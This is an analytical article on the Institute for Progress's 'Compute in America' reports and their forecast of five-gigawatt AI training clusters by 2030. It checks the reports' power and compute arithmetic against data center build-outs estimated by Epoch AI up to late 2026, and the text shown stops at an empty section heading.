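# The Institute for Progress's "Compute in America" forecast of five-gigawatt AI clusters

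## The report and the terms it uses

*Compute in America* is a series of three reports on the data centers used for artificial intelligence and whether the United States can supply the electricity to run them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, D.C., published it between June 2024 and February 2025. In the second report, Tim Fist and Arnab Datta forecast that by 2030 the largest groups of linked computers for training AI models would each draw around five gigawatts (GW), about the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. They doubted that the American power system could keep up, and in the third report they asked the federal government to intervene.

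### The institute, the authors and the series

The institute was founded in 2022, according to *Institute for Progress* (2025), a profile by Giving Green, a clean-energy funder that planned to give it a grant. In a March 2025 submission to the federal government, the Institute for Progress (2025) described itself as a non-partisan think tank focused on innovation policy. Its staff work on scientific institutions, skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. On its *Team* page, the institute lists foundations such as Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among its funders and states that it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments. Its refusal of corporate donations matters here because the series recommends public help for some of the richest companies in the world.

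Fist directs the institute's work on emerging technology. His institute profile, *Tim Fist*, lists earlier jobs as a machine learning engineer and as head of strategy at Fathom Radiant, a maker of AI hardware. Datta directs infrastructure policy. According to the Institute for Progress, he has a law degree and once worked for Senator Michael Bennet. He also holds a post at Employ America, another policy organization.

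The series began on June 10, 2024 with an overview, the Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024). The overview set three aims: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, develop new energy technologies for it, and speed up work on protecting AI models from theft. It promised a plan "over the coming weeks", and the last part of the series came out nearly eight months later.

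Brian Potter, a senior infrastructure fellow at the institute, wrote the first part, *How to Build an AI Data Center*, dated June 20, 2024. It is mostly an engineering primer. A data center is a building full of computers stacked in tall racks, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat that the cooling system must remove. Potter explained that AI strains buildings designed for ordinary computing because its racks draw much more power. A rack in a typical data center draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, whereas a rack with 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 40, and one of Nvidia's then-new GB200 systems draws 120. Air cooling stops working at around 20 to 30 kilowatts a rack, or perhaps 50 with extra heat exchangers, so the newest chips need liquid cooling and often a new building. Potter also found that power was already a bottleneck. One energy consultant described data centers that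 took one to two years to build but three years to get electricity, if they got it at all.

The Institute for Progress then published Fist and Datta's forecast in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States* on October 23, 2024. Their policy plan, *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook*, appeared on February 3, 2025. On January 14, after the forecast but before the playbook, President Biden signed an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Fist and Datta wrote the playbook partly in response to it. The playbook's main idea is the special compute zone, a region where the government would speed up power and permits in return for security commitments. Fist and Datta had suggested such zones in a paragraph at the end of the October report, but the full proposal came after Biden's order.

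### Accelerators, clusters and campuses

An accelerator is a chip specialised for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). Because accelerators differ a good deal in speed, analysts often use H100-equivalents rather than chip counts. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100.

A cluster is a set of connected accelerators that can work on one task. A campus is a group of data center buildings on one site or close together. Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, for instance, had three data centers when Fist and Datta wrote. A cluster can fill part of one building or span several campuses. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters to span several campuses, because it is hard to bring gigawatts of power to a single place. Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center,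 but nobody had yet reported a leading-edge training run across campuses far apart from each other. Such runs are hard to engineer because thousands of accelerators must exchange results at regular intervals, and a delay in one part of the cluster holds up the rest.

The definition of a cluster varies. In October 2024 Fist and Datta defined it as interconnected computers that *can* process the same workload. In March 2025, on the podcast of the national security site Lawfare, Fist described it as the networked chips that a company *uses* to train a model (Frazier, Fist and colleagues (2025), in *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure*). Several campuses with fast enough links between them count as one cluster under the 2024 definition even if their owner never runs a single job across them, but under the podcast definition they count only once a company trains a model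 on all of them. Anyone checking the five-gigawatt figure against real sites has to choose between these definitions.

Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. In 2024 Fist and Datta argued that inference could use older chips in groups of tens, in data centers close to customers so that answers come back quickly. Training, they said, needed tens of thousands of accelerators at once but could be done anywhere with enough land, power and expertise. That is why the forecast concerns training clusters, and why Fist and Datta worried about where those clusters would be built, since a company that cannot get power in Virginia can train its model in Abu Dhabi.

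### Power, and how much of it

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) a million and a gigawatt (GW) a billion. Potter equated 100 MW, the draw of a large data center in 2024, with the power used by about 75,000 homes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 90% of the United Kingdom's generating capacity, so a single five-gigawatt cluster would equal about 15% of it.

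To show how much power demand could grow, Fist and Datta compared GPT-4's training cluster with a planned supercomputer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on 25,000 GPUs that drew around 30 MW, as much power as 25,000 American households use. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a single supercomputer, "Phase 5" of a joint building program, that would need up to 5 GW, over 150 times as much, and might start up as soon as 2028. The GPT-4 figures came from the research firm SemiAnalysis and the 5 GW plan from a news report in The Information.

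The largest clusters under construction in late 2024 lay between those two points, with about 100,000 accelerators each. The report's summary puts their power at tens of megawatts, but its main text puts it at hundreds. The main text is closer. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers, need up to about 128 MW before cooling. This is consistent with the playbook, where the Institute for Progress put a 5 GW cluster at around 50 times the size of the largest then in existence, which implies about 100 MW for the latter.

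Two sources can give different power figures for the same campus because one reports IT power and the other reports total facility power. IT power is what the computing hardware alone needs. Total facility power adds cooling, losses in electrical equipment and other overheads. The ratio of total power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE, and a PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. Potter gave an average of around 2.5 for large data centers in 2007 and a little over 1.5 in 2024, with Google at 1.1 and Meta at 1.09. For their worldwide estimate, Fist and Datta assumed 1.3 for AI data centers. At that ratio, total power is 30% higher than IT power, so a site with a 5 GW supply can run about 3.8 GW of computers, and 5 GW of computers need a supply of 6.5 GW.

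Firm power is electricity available around the clock, whatever the weather. AI companies want it because their hardware costs so much more than the electricity. In the playbook, the Institute for Progress put the cost of building an H100 data center at about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the cost of power at 5% of that. On the podcast, Fist said electricity was more like 10% of the total cost of ownership, which is still a small share. Leaving an accelerator idle therefore wastes far more money than it saves on electricity. For this reason, Fist and Datta wrote in October 2024 that solar and wind were mostly unsuitable for AI data centers. By February, they allowed that sufficient battery storage could also provide power around the clock.

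Interconnection, the process of approving a power plant or large electricity user and connecting it to the grid, is slow in the United States. Fist and Datta cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory count of nearly 12,000 energy projects waiting in the queue. Their combined generating capacity was 1,570 GW, more than that of all existing American power plants. Developers typically withdraw over 70% of such projects because of long waits and the cost of new lines. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, much of it spent getting permits from every jurisdiction on the route.

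Behind-the-meter generation avoids much of this because the power plant stands on or next to the site that uses its output, so the electricity never passes through the public grid. The plant might be a bank of gas turbines, or an existing nuclear plant that sells part of its output to a new data center next door, as in Amazon's deal for up to 960 MW. A deal of the second kind adds no generating capacity, and other customers may have to find their power elsewhere. Opponents of the Amazon deal argued that it would raise other users' costs. Some states also make a company register as a utility before it can generate its own power, which is slow and expensive.

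### Five conclusions, and three kinds of claim

Fist and Datta drew five conclusions in October 2024:

1. To stay at the forefront of AI, the United States will probably have to be able to build 5 GW clusters within five years.
2. AI data centers worldwide could need over 130 GW more power by 2030, while forecasters expected American generation to grow by only 30 GW, much of it unavailable or unusable for AI.
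3. Because power is short at home, American AI firms are increasingly looking abroad, for example to Brazil and the United Arab Emirates.
4. New power capacity is the main technological barrier to 5 GW clusters in the United States, and behind-the-meter generation is the most viable way past it.
5. All this investment will count for little if the new data centers are as easy to steal from as the existing ones.

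The list runs together a forecast, a warning and a goal, and they need different tests.

Fist and Datta forecast that the largest clusters will need around 5 GW by 2030. They based this on companies' announced plans and on the growth of training computation, which had risen about fivefold a year. Their summary includes the condition "provided sufficient power is available", and elsewhere they assume that past trends continue. The forecast covers the whole world, so a cluster in any country could confirm it. Fist stated it more firmly in the March 2025 interview with Frazier and colleagues, where he dropped the condition about power. He said that a single training cluster would need at least 1 GW by 2027 and at least 5 GW by 2030.

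In 2024, Fist and Datta warned that, on the path they saw, most new AI data center capacity would have to be built outside the United States. They also claimed, without hedging, that using the grid to power multiple new gigawatt-scale training clusters in America before 2030 "will not be possible" on that path. The broader warning is hard to test because warnings are meant to prompt action. If companies buy gas turbines by the hundred and the capacity stays in America, the authors can fairly reply that the path changed. Readers can still check whether the grid and the power industry did as badly as Fist and Datta assumed.

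The goal is to have 5 GW clusters on American soil within five years, which means by late 2029 if counted from the October report. Datta (2025), in *Compute in America*, a talk from May of that year, gave the aim as secure five-gigawatt clusters at home in three to five years. This is a recommendation, and power figures can't settle whether the reasons for it are sound. Fist and Datta gave three: the country with the biggest clusters will capture much of the economic value of AI, the American government can better oversee models that companies train at home, and American intelligence agencies can better protect those models. Their fifth conclusion qualifies the third reason. A thief who copies a finished model can run it for a small fraction of what it cost to train, so a badly secured American cluster might help the country's rivals.

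The forecast, the goal and the warning can have different outcomes. A 5 GW cluster in Texas by 2029 would confirm the forecast, meet the goal in terms of size, and count against the warning. The same cluster in Abu Dhabi would also confirm the forecast but would not meet the goal. If nobody can build one anywhere because there isn't enough electricity, the forecast's condition will not have been met, and the forecast should not be counted as either a success or a mistake.

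## How the report calculated its figures

Fist and Datta based the 5 GW forecast on the fivefold yearly growth in training computation and on companies' plans. They compared worldwide AI power demand with the expected growth in American generation to argue that the United States might not have enough power for such clusters. Most of the calculations are correct, but several are not, and the figure for American generation is the weakest.

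### From training computation to cluster size

Analysts count training computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A cluster's throughput is the number of operations it can perform each second at its peak. Real training runs reach only part of that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data, and engineers call the fraction utilisation. The three quantities multiply:

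training computation = peak throughput × utilisation × running time

A company that wants five times the computation can run its cluster for longer or use more of its capacity, so the cluster doesn't have to be five times as fast.

In the October 2024 report from the Institute for Progress, Fist and Datta took the fivefold rate from Epoch AI's data and explained it by two trends. The computing power a dollar buys was growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on training hardware by a factor of two to three. Together, these give growth of 3 to 4.5 times a year, and lower-precision arithmetic and better software added further growth. They also considered whether developers would run out of text. A leading training run in 2030 would need around 400 trillion words, slightly more than the 375 trillion they expected to be publicly available. They thought images, video and machine-generated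 data could fill the gap.

A developer can get more computation from a cluster by training for longer and using more of its capacity. Training GPT-4 took about 70 times the computation of GPT-3, released three years earlier, on a cluster with only 6 times the throughput. The run lasted 95 days instead of 15 (6.3 times as long), and utilisation rose from 20% to 33% (a factor of 1.65). Multiplying 6 by 6.3 by 1.65 gives about 63, which is consistent with 70 given that the inputs are rounded.

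Fist and Datta argued that developers could not repeat this for long. Perfect utilisation, which nobody expects to reach, would let a cluster do at most 2.5 times as much computation in the same time. Runs could grow to about 14 months, 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's. Together, these changes would allow 11 times as much computation, an increase that takes 18 months when computation grows fivefold a year. After that, clusters have to grow. The factor of 2.5 assumes that utilisation starts at 40% rather than GPT-4's 33%, but starting from 33% would add only about a month.

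The 14-month limit comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which considers a developer who must finish a model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time for training but lets the developer use better chips. If the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous yearly rate *g*, a run from time *S* to time *T* performs computation proportional to e^(*gS*) × (*T* − *S*), which is greatest when the run lasts 1/*g* years. With chip improvement alone, *g* is 0.281 and the best length is 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms, at 0.541, raises *g* to 0.822 and shortens the best length to about 1.2 years. If budgets also grow and the developer can't add chips during the run, the best length falls to 6.5 months.

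That limit on the length of a training run was probably already too long when Fist and Datta used it. A rate of 0.541 means that algorithms become 1.7 times as efficient each year. That figure comes from computer vision, and Fist and Datta's own report gives about 3 times for language models. Epoch AI later redid the calculation with the faster rate and got 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2. That cuts the total slack from 11 times to about 7, which covers 14 months of growth instead of 18. Epoch AI also found that leading training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach the limit around 2027.

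Once training runs stop getting longer, developers would need bigger clusters to keep training compute growing at the same rate, but they could also accept slower growth, as Epoch AI pointed out. Utilisation might also get worse. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, adding chips to a run increases the data that must move between them. With present technology and a three-month run, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic beyond about 2×10^28 FLOP. Fist and Datta did not model this limit. At fivefold annual growth from the largest run known in mid-2025, developers would reach it near the end of 2027.

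Turning computation into watts is the thinnest part of the derivation. Fist and Datta wrote that models released in 2026 could need upwards of 100,000 GPUs and those released in 2030 more than a million. They mentioned assumptions about training time, chip type and power use but gave no values for them. A later white paper, EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), fills the gap. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, wrote it with Epoch AI and used a simple formula:

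growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

Power grows about 2.3 times a year when computation grows 4 times, run length 1.26 times and efficiency 1.4 times. For the future, the white paper assumes that each year computation will grow 4.2 times, efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% and runs will lengthen by 10% to 20%. The largest training run, which drew about 100 MW in early 2025, would then draw 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

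Fist and Datta's 5 GW is near the bottom of that range and lower than their own growth rate implies. With fivefold growth and the most favourable of EPRI's assumptions on efficiency and run length, the formula shows power growing 2.7 times a year and reaching about 15 GW in early 2030. The 5 GW figure does match the past growth of power itself. Going from GPT-4's 30 MW in 2023 to 5 GW in 2030 requires growth of 2.1 times a year, and EPRI and Epoch AI measured 2.1 to 2.2 times for the largest training runs. This match is the best evidence for the figure, although the white paper did not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much electricity.

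### The company plans behind 5 GW

Fist and Datta wrote that companies' plans were in line with the training trend. But only one of those plans, Microsoft and OpenAI's Phase 5, was for a 5 GW training cluster, and it was known from a single news report in March 2024. The other American training clusters they described were much smaller. At least four potential clusters of 100,000 accelerators were one to two years from completion, including a Microsoft and OpenAI site in Wisconsin that would draw a little over 100 MW. The 5 GW campus in Brazil was a data center developer's pitch for a site, not an AI company's plan to train a model.

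Fist and Datta relied on Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* for their claims about training data and chip supply. That study also examined US power supply. It judged that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW would likely be possible by 2030, and it found that a training run spread over several sites could draw 2 to 45 GW. It took the top of the campus range from the same news report of the OpenAI and Microsoft plan, and from reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted 5 GW campuses. Its 5 GW figure is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the forecast. The trend in power use is separate evidence, because it gives about 5 GW without relying on Phase 5.

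Phase 5 did not last in its original form. By August 2025, according to EPRI, Microsoft had possibly pulled out, and OpenAI's much larger $500 billion program had taken over the name Stargate. But other companies had started to use similar numbers. Anthropic predicted that leading training runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, though it gave no concrete plan for building one, and Meta was planning a Louisiana campus that might eventually reach 5 GW. More company plans support the forecast now than in 2024, but they are still weak evidence because, as Fist and Datta noted, firms were making many speculative bids for power.

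### Five estimates of worldwide demand

Fist and Datta gave five estimates of total AI power demand, using three methods. One counts accelerators as they leave the factory. Another uses SemiAnalysis's data on more than 3,500 North American data centers, together with worldwide data and satellite images. The third is a Goldman Sachs forecast that combined expected server shipments with expected demand for computing.

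| Method | Growth in worldwide AI power demand | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator production | 130 GW | 2024–2030 |
| Accelerator production, with PUE falling from 1.3 to 1.05 | 105 GW | 2024–2030 |
| SemiAnalysis | 90 GW | 2024–2028 |
| SemiAnalysis, with falling PUE | 78 GW | 2024–2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | about 20 GW | 2024–2030 |

The 130 GW in the summary is the highest of the five. Fist and Datta calculated it as follows:

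1. Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped 3.85 million data center GPUs in 2023, and Google received about 965,000 TPUs, for a total of 4.8 million accelerators.
2. Production grows 50% a year, the rate that the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC forecast for its AI work.
3. Accelerators last four years on average, so a quarter of them retire each year.
4. An H100 server draws up to 1,275 watts per GPU. At 80% of the maximum, that is 1,020 watts. A TPU needs 277 watts.
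5. The PUE is 1.3.

With four GPUs for every TPU, the average accelerator draws about 1.13 kilowatts in total. On these inputs, the world's stock grows from about 8 million accelerators drawing 9 GW in 2024 to about 122 million drawing 139 GW in 2030. The increase of 130 GW matches the report's headline figure.

The figure can be reproduced only by counting new accelerators among the quarter that retire each year, which is a harsh assumption. If every accelerator ran for exactly four years, the same production would add about 200 GW. Fist and Datta also held the power of each chip constant. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the IT power of a GB200, the chip generation after the H100, at 2.09 kilowatts, compared with 1.45 for the H100. Fist and Datta introduced the production method to set an upper bound on demand, but other reasonable inputs would give a higher number.

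Evidence since 2024 fits the upper estimates better than Goldman Sachs's. Using four methods based on chip sales and investment, EPRI projected that worldwide AI power capacity would grow by 50 to 130 GW, from 10 GW in 2025 to between 60 and 140 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's worldwide draw in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts, and the production method gives about 26 GW for that year. TPU shipments have also grown about as fast as assumed. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would total 3.2 million, close to the 3.3 million implied by growth of 50% a year from 2023. However, that quarter was unusually strong, with shipments up about 65% on the previous one.

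### Where the arithmetic fails

Fist and Datta wrote that 50% yearly growth would raise production to around 40 million accelerators a year by 2030. But seven years of 50% growth from 4.8 million gives 82 million. Production would reach only 40 million if it grew about 35% a year, and power demand would then rise by about 67 GW instead of 130 GW. The 130 GW estimate must therefore be based on the 82 million figure, and the mistake is only in the text.

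The percentages contain a smaller error. The report says the growth in AI demand equals 60% to 330% of the growth in American generation, which Fist and Datta put at 30 GW. But the high figure, 130 GW, is about 430% of 30 GW, or 330% more than 30 GW. The low figure, Goldman Sachs's 20 GW, is 67% of 30 GW, so the low end of the range is a share while the high end is a percentage increase. Correcting the high end would strengthen Fist and Datta's point.

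If a million accelerators drew 5 GW, each would use 5 kilowatts. The appendix implies about 1.3 for a GPU with its cooling, and even a GB200 would use only about 2.7 at the same PUE. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is that a million was far too low. Computation that grows fivefold each year increases 625 times between 2026 and 2030. If training runs became 4.4 times as long over those years, and chips became 1.5 times as fast each year, companies would still need 28 times as many chips. Starting from 100,000, that makes 2.8 million, which would draw 3.7 GW at the appendix's rate. This error doesn't undermine the power forecast, but the chip count is a poor test of it, because a company could pass a million accelerators with well under 3 GW.

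The 30 GW figure for American generation matters most. Fist and Datta took it from the *Annual Energy Outlook 2021* of the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency. The outlook came out before ChatGPT and was three years old when they wrote. Power companies build for the demand they expect, so a 2021 forecast of slow growth largely shows that forecasters did not anticipate AI, rather than how much the industry could build once customers asked for more.

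The warning that most new AI capacity would go abroad depends on this number. Even if AI data centers got all 30 new gigawatts, that would cover only 23% of the 130 GW estimate or 29% of the 105 GW one, so most capacity would have to go elsewhere. SemiAnalysis's estimates give a similar result over their shorter period. Under Goldman Sachs's estimate, all the new capacity could stay in the United States. Fist and Datta added that even most *training* might have to move abroad. If half of the new capacity goes to training, 30 GW would cover 46% of that half under the 130 GW estimate and 57% under the 105 GW one. The claim about training therefore holds only with the highest estimate or with heavy competition for power from other users. If American generation grew two or three times as fast as forecast in the 2021 outlook, both claims would be much harder to defend.

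### Training computation since 2024

On November 5, 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave fivefold yearly growth in training compute for leading language models, but that is an average since 2020, and recent data points are scarce. In July 2026 the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5×10^26 FLOP, roughly 25 times as much as GPT-4, which implies about fourfold yearly growth between the two models. Another year of fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5×10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Companies may well have done one without publishing enough for outsiders to measure it.

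Spending suggests that the largest developers can still afford such growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. A dollar also buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so their computing capacity could be growing roughly 6-fold and 4.5-fold a year, respectively.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly, with the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A few developers can grow faster than the total for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which leaves them room to do so. They can also move capacity from other work to training, but according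 to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, this sustains fivefold growth in training for only another one to two years.

Slower growth in training computation would probably lower the power forecast without making 5 GW implausible. EPRI expected the largest training runs to draw 1 to 2 GW in 2028. If training computation grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year from then on, EPRI's assumptions about efficiency and run length would give 2 to 6 GW in 2030. Fist and Datta's 5 GW would be near the top of that range.

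### How companies divide their computing

Fist and Datta expected AI computing to split about evenly between training and inference, because developers can trade one for the other. Using ten times more computing to train a model can reduce the computing needed to run it to as little as a tenth. If a company uses 1 unit of computing for training and 99 for inference, raising training to 10 units could cut inference to 9.9, reducing the total by about 80%. They also cited Google, where inference took about 60% of AI computing between 2019 and 2021.

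Newer figures support a rough balance between research and inference. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60 to 40.

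In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI estimates that experiments, dead ends and unreleased models use many times as much computation as the final runs that produce finished models. A company that trains a single model on 5 GW will therefore probably need several times that in total. OpenAI's entire computing fleet had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and only a fraction of it would have been working on any one model.

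The expectation that inference would run in small groups of older chips near customers, while training moved to giant remote sites, has proved less accurate. Generating a single answer may still take only a few accelerators, but companies also run inference on their large clusters. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* cited a source familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to save money, which would make sense if training and inference compete for the same chips. SpaceX, which now runs xAI's data centers, rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google.

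A campus's power supply only sets an upper limit on the training that happens there. Amazon is building a campus of about 2.2 GW in Indiana for Anthropic, and EPRI notes that it could reportedly host a single very large training run. Amazon may instead use it to train smaller models or serve customers, especially as the chips age.

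## What has been built, where, and on what power

By late November 2026, the largest AI data center was Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 MW of IT power. That is well ahead of the pace the 5 GW forecast requires, but this figure and those below are outside estimates, made mostly without the companies' help.

### How Epoch AI measures a site

Companies match a site's cooling equipment to the heat from its computers, so the equipment gives a good idea of the site's power. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, and then count the cooling units around each building. They convert the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products:

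IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

When the researchers know which chips a site contains, they multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and add 14% for other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies seldom disclose their chips. The researchers also check permits for backup generators. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

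Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2 therefore probably has between 0.9 and 1.7 GW, and might not be the largest site. Some errors are larger. The researchers once got an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

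The database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so it has probably missed few record holders, though it could have missed one abroad. It adds a planned site only once construction has started, so the database covers only the next two or three years of openings. A 5 GW campus that opens in 2030 might not be in the database yet.

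### The largest sites against the forecast

| Site | Owner | IT power, November 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

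The order changed during the month. On November 6, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

In September 2024, a month before Fist and Datta published their forecast, the record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, also in Memphis. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the record had since doubled every seven months, and Colossus 2's present size fits that rate. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more computing per watt. The single-site power record has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

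The largest AI clusters drew about 100 MW in late 2024. Steady growth from there to the 5 GW in Fist and Datta's forecast would require about 0.5 GW by November 2026 if the target date is late 2029, or a little over 0.35 GW if it is the end of 2030. Colossus 2 is at least twice as large as either path requires, even before adding cooling. With Epoch AI's default overhead of 40% for such sites, its total power is about 1.7 GW. To reach 5 GW of total power by the end of 2030, the record would have to grow by a factor of only 1.3 a year from now on, or 1.4 if the 5 GW means IT power.

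At the recent pace, the record would pass 5 GW in early 2028, but nobody is building anything that large. The largest plan Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. Adding a typical 20% overhead brings the total to 2.7 GW, about half of what Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly wanted from Phase 5 in the same year. New Carlisle should reach 1,925 MW and Stargate New Mexico 1,750 MW, also in 2028.

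Construction has run late at some sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that the five sites in the table would pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. By November only Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene had done so, assuming the usual overheads. The expected completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin has slipped from September 2027 to the spring of 2028. However, Colossus 2 now has slightly more than the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI predicted for 2026.

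Announcements are a much poorer guide to what gets built. OpenAI's Stargate program should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but in April 2026 it had 0.3 GW in operation, all of it at Abilene. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which might eventually reach 5 GW, has no working computers yet and should have about 1.6 GW of IT power in 2028. The developer Crusoe has said a site in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW, but its project there is for 1.8 GW.

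A large site is also not necessarily a large training cluster. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2: SpaceX's own AI business, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. Fist predicted that a single training cluster would reach 1 GW by 2027. Sites of that size now exist, but no company has disclosed a training run that used a whole one.

### Counting several campuses as one cluster

Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters to span several campuses, so judging their forecast by single sites may be too strict. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them.

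So far, counting neighboring campuses together makes little difference. In 2024 Fist and Datta pointed to Google's Papillion campus and three others nearby as a possible gigawatt-scale cluster. In Epoch AI's data for mid-2026, Google's four campuses around Omaha, Lincoln and Council Bluffs had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in total, two-thirds as many as the largest single site. Google's campuses around Columbus, Ohio, together exceed 1 GW, but only about half of that serves AI, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

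The choice of definition will matter more by the end of the decade. Microsoft has said it wants a network for training across distant regions. Its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, if linked, would have about 3.5 GW in total in 2028. The planned Stargate sites would together pass 5 GW by 2029 if OpenAI finishes them on time. If the links between them were fast enough, the forecast would come true a year early under Fist and Datta's original definition, which requires only that the computers be able to work on the same task. Under Fist's later definition, OpenAI would also have to train a model on all of them.

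Companies have trained models across multiple sites, but little is public about the distances or power involved. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a 2025 paper on how governments might oversee such training, gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of a model trained across many sites and xAI's Grok 3 as one trained at a single site. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI says that clusters of several campuses are uncommon and have been demonstrated only at scales smaller than the largest training runs.

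It also worked out whether a 10 GW run could use 23 sites across the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch of data, and the sites would then combine their results before starting the next batch. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion, which makes about 1.8 million batches.
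2. To finish in 100 days, the sites must process each batch in just under 5 seconds.
3. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and with a very fast connection the whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds.
4. The exchanges therefore add less than 5% to the training time, even if the chips wait for each one to finish.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers. The weak point is Epoch AI's assumption that each site can already coordinate its own chips. The run would use 5×10^28 FLOP, more than twice the level at which Epoch AI's earlier study found that moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power, because linked sites are harder to run and have more points of failure.

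### The case for on-site power

The warning about power was based on the high price of chips compared with electricity. If electricity is 5% of costs, as the playbook estimates, leaving chips idle for 18 days loses a company as much as paying double for power all year. Fist and Datta thought the grid could not supply enough firm power in time, because new transmission lines take a decade to build and construction had fallen from 4,000 miles in 2013 to about 500 miles a year.

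That left on-site generation, and Fist and Datta ranked the options mainly by how soon a company could have them running. Existing nuclear plants could sell some of their output immediately, but their number was limited. Gas turbines came next. A large new reactor would not be ready until around 2030 even if everything went well, and hydroelectric projects were too small and took too long to license.

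The Institute for Progress had more hope for geothermal power, which uses heat from deep underground. In the playbook, it calculated that 5 GW could come from 1,500 wells, far fewer than the oil and gas industry had drilled in five years. But the leading company, Fervo, had so far built only a 3.5 MW project. Small modular reactors, which factories would make in sections, were also unproven. The first ones in Russia and China took 11 and 9 years to build, and an American project collapsed despite $1.4 billion in government funding.

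Gas had a supply problem too. The playbook cited reports that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had sold out beyond 2030.

### How the sites get their power

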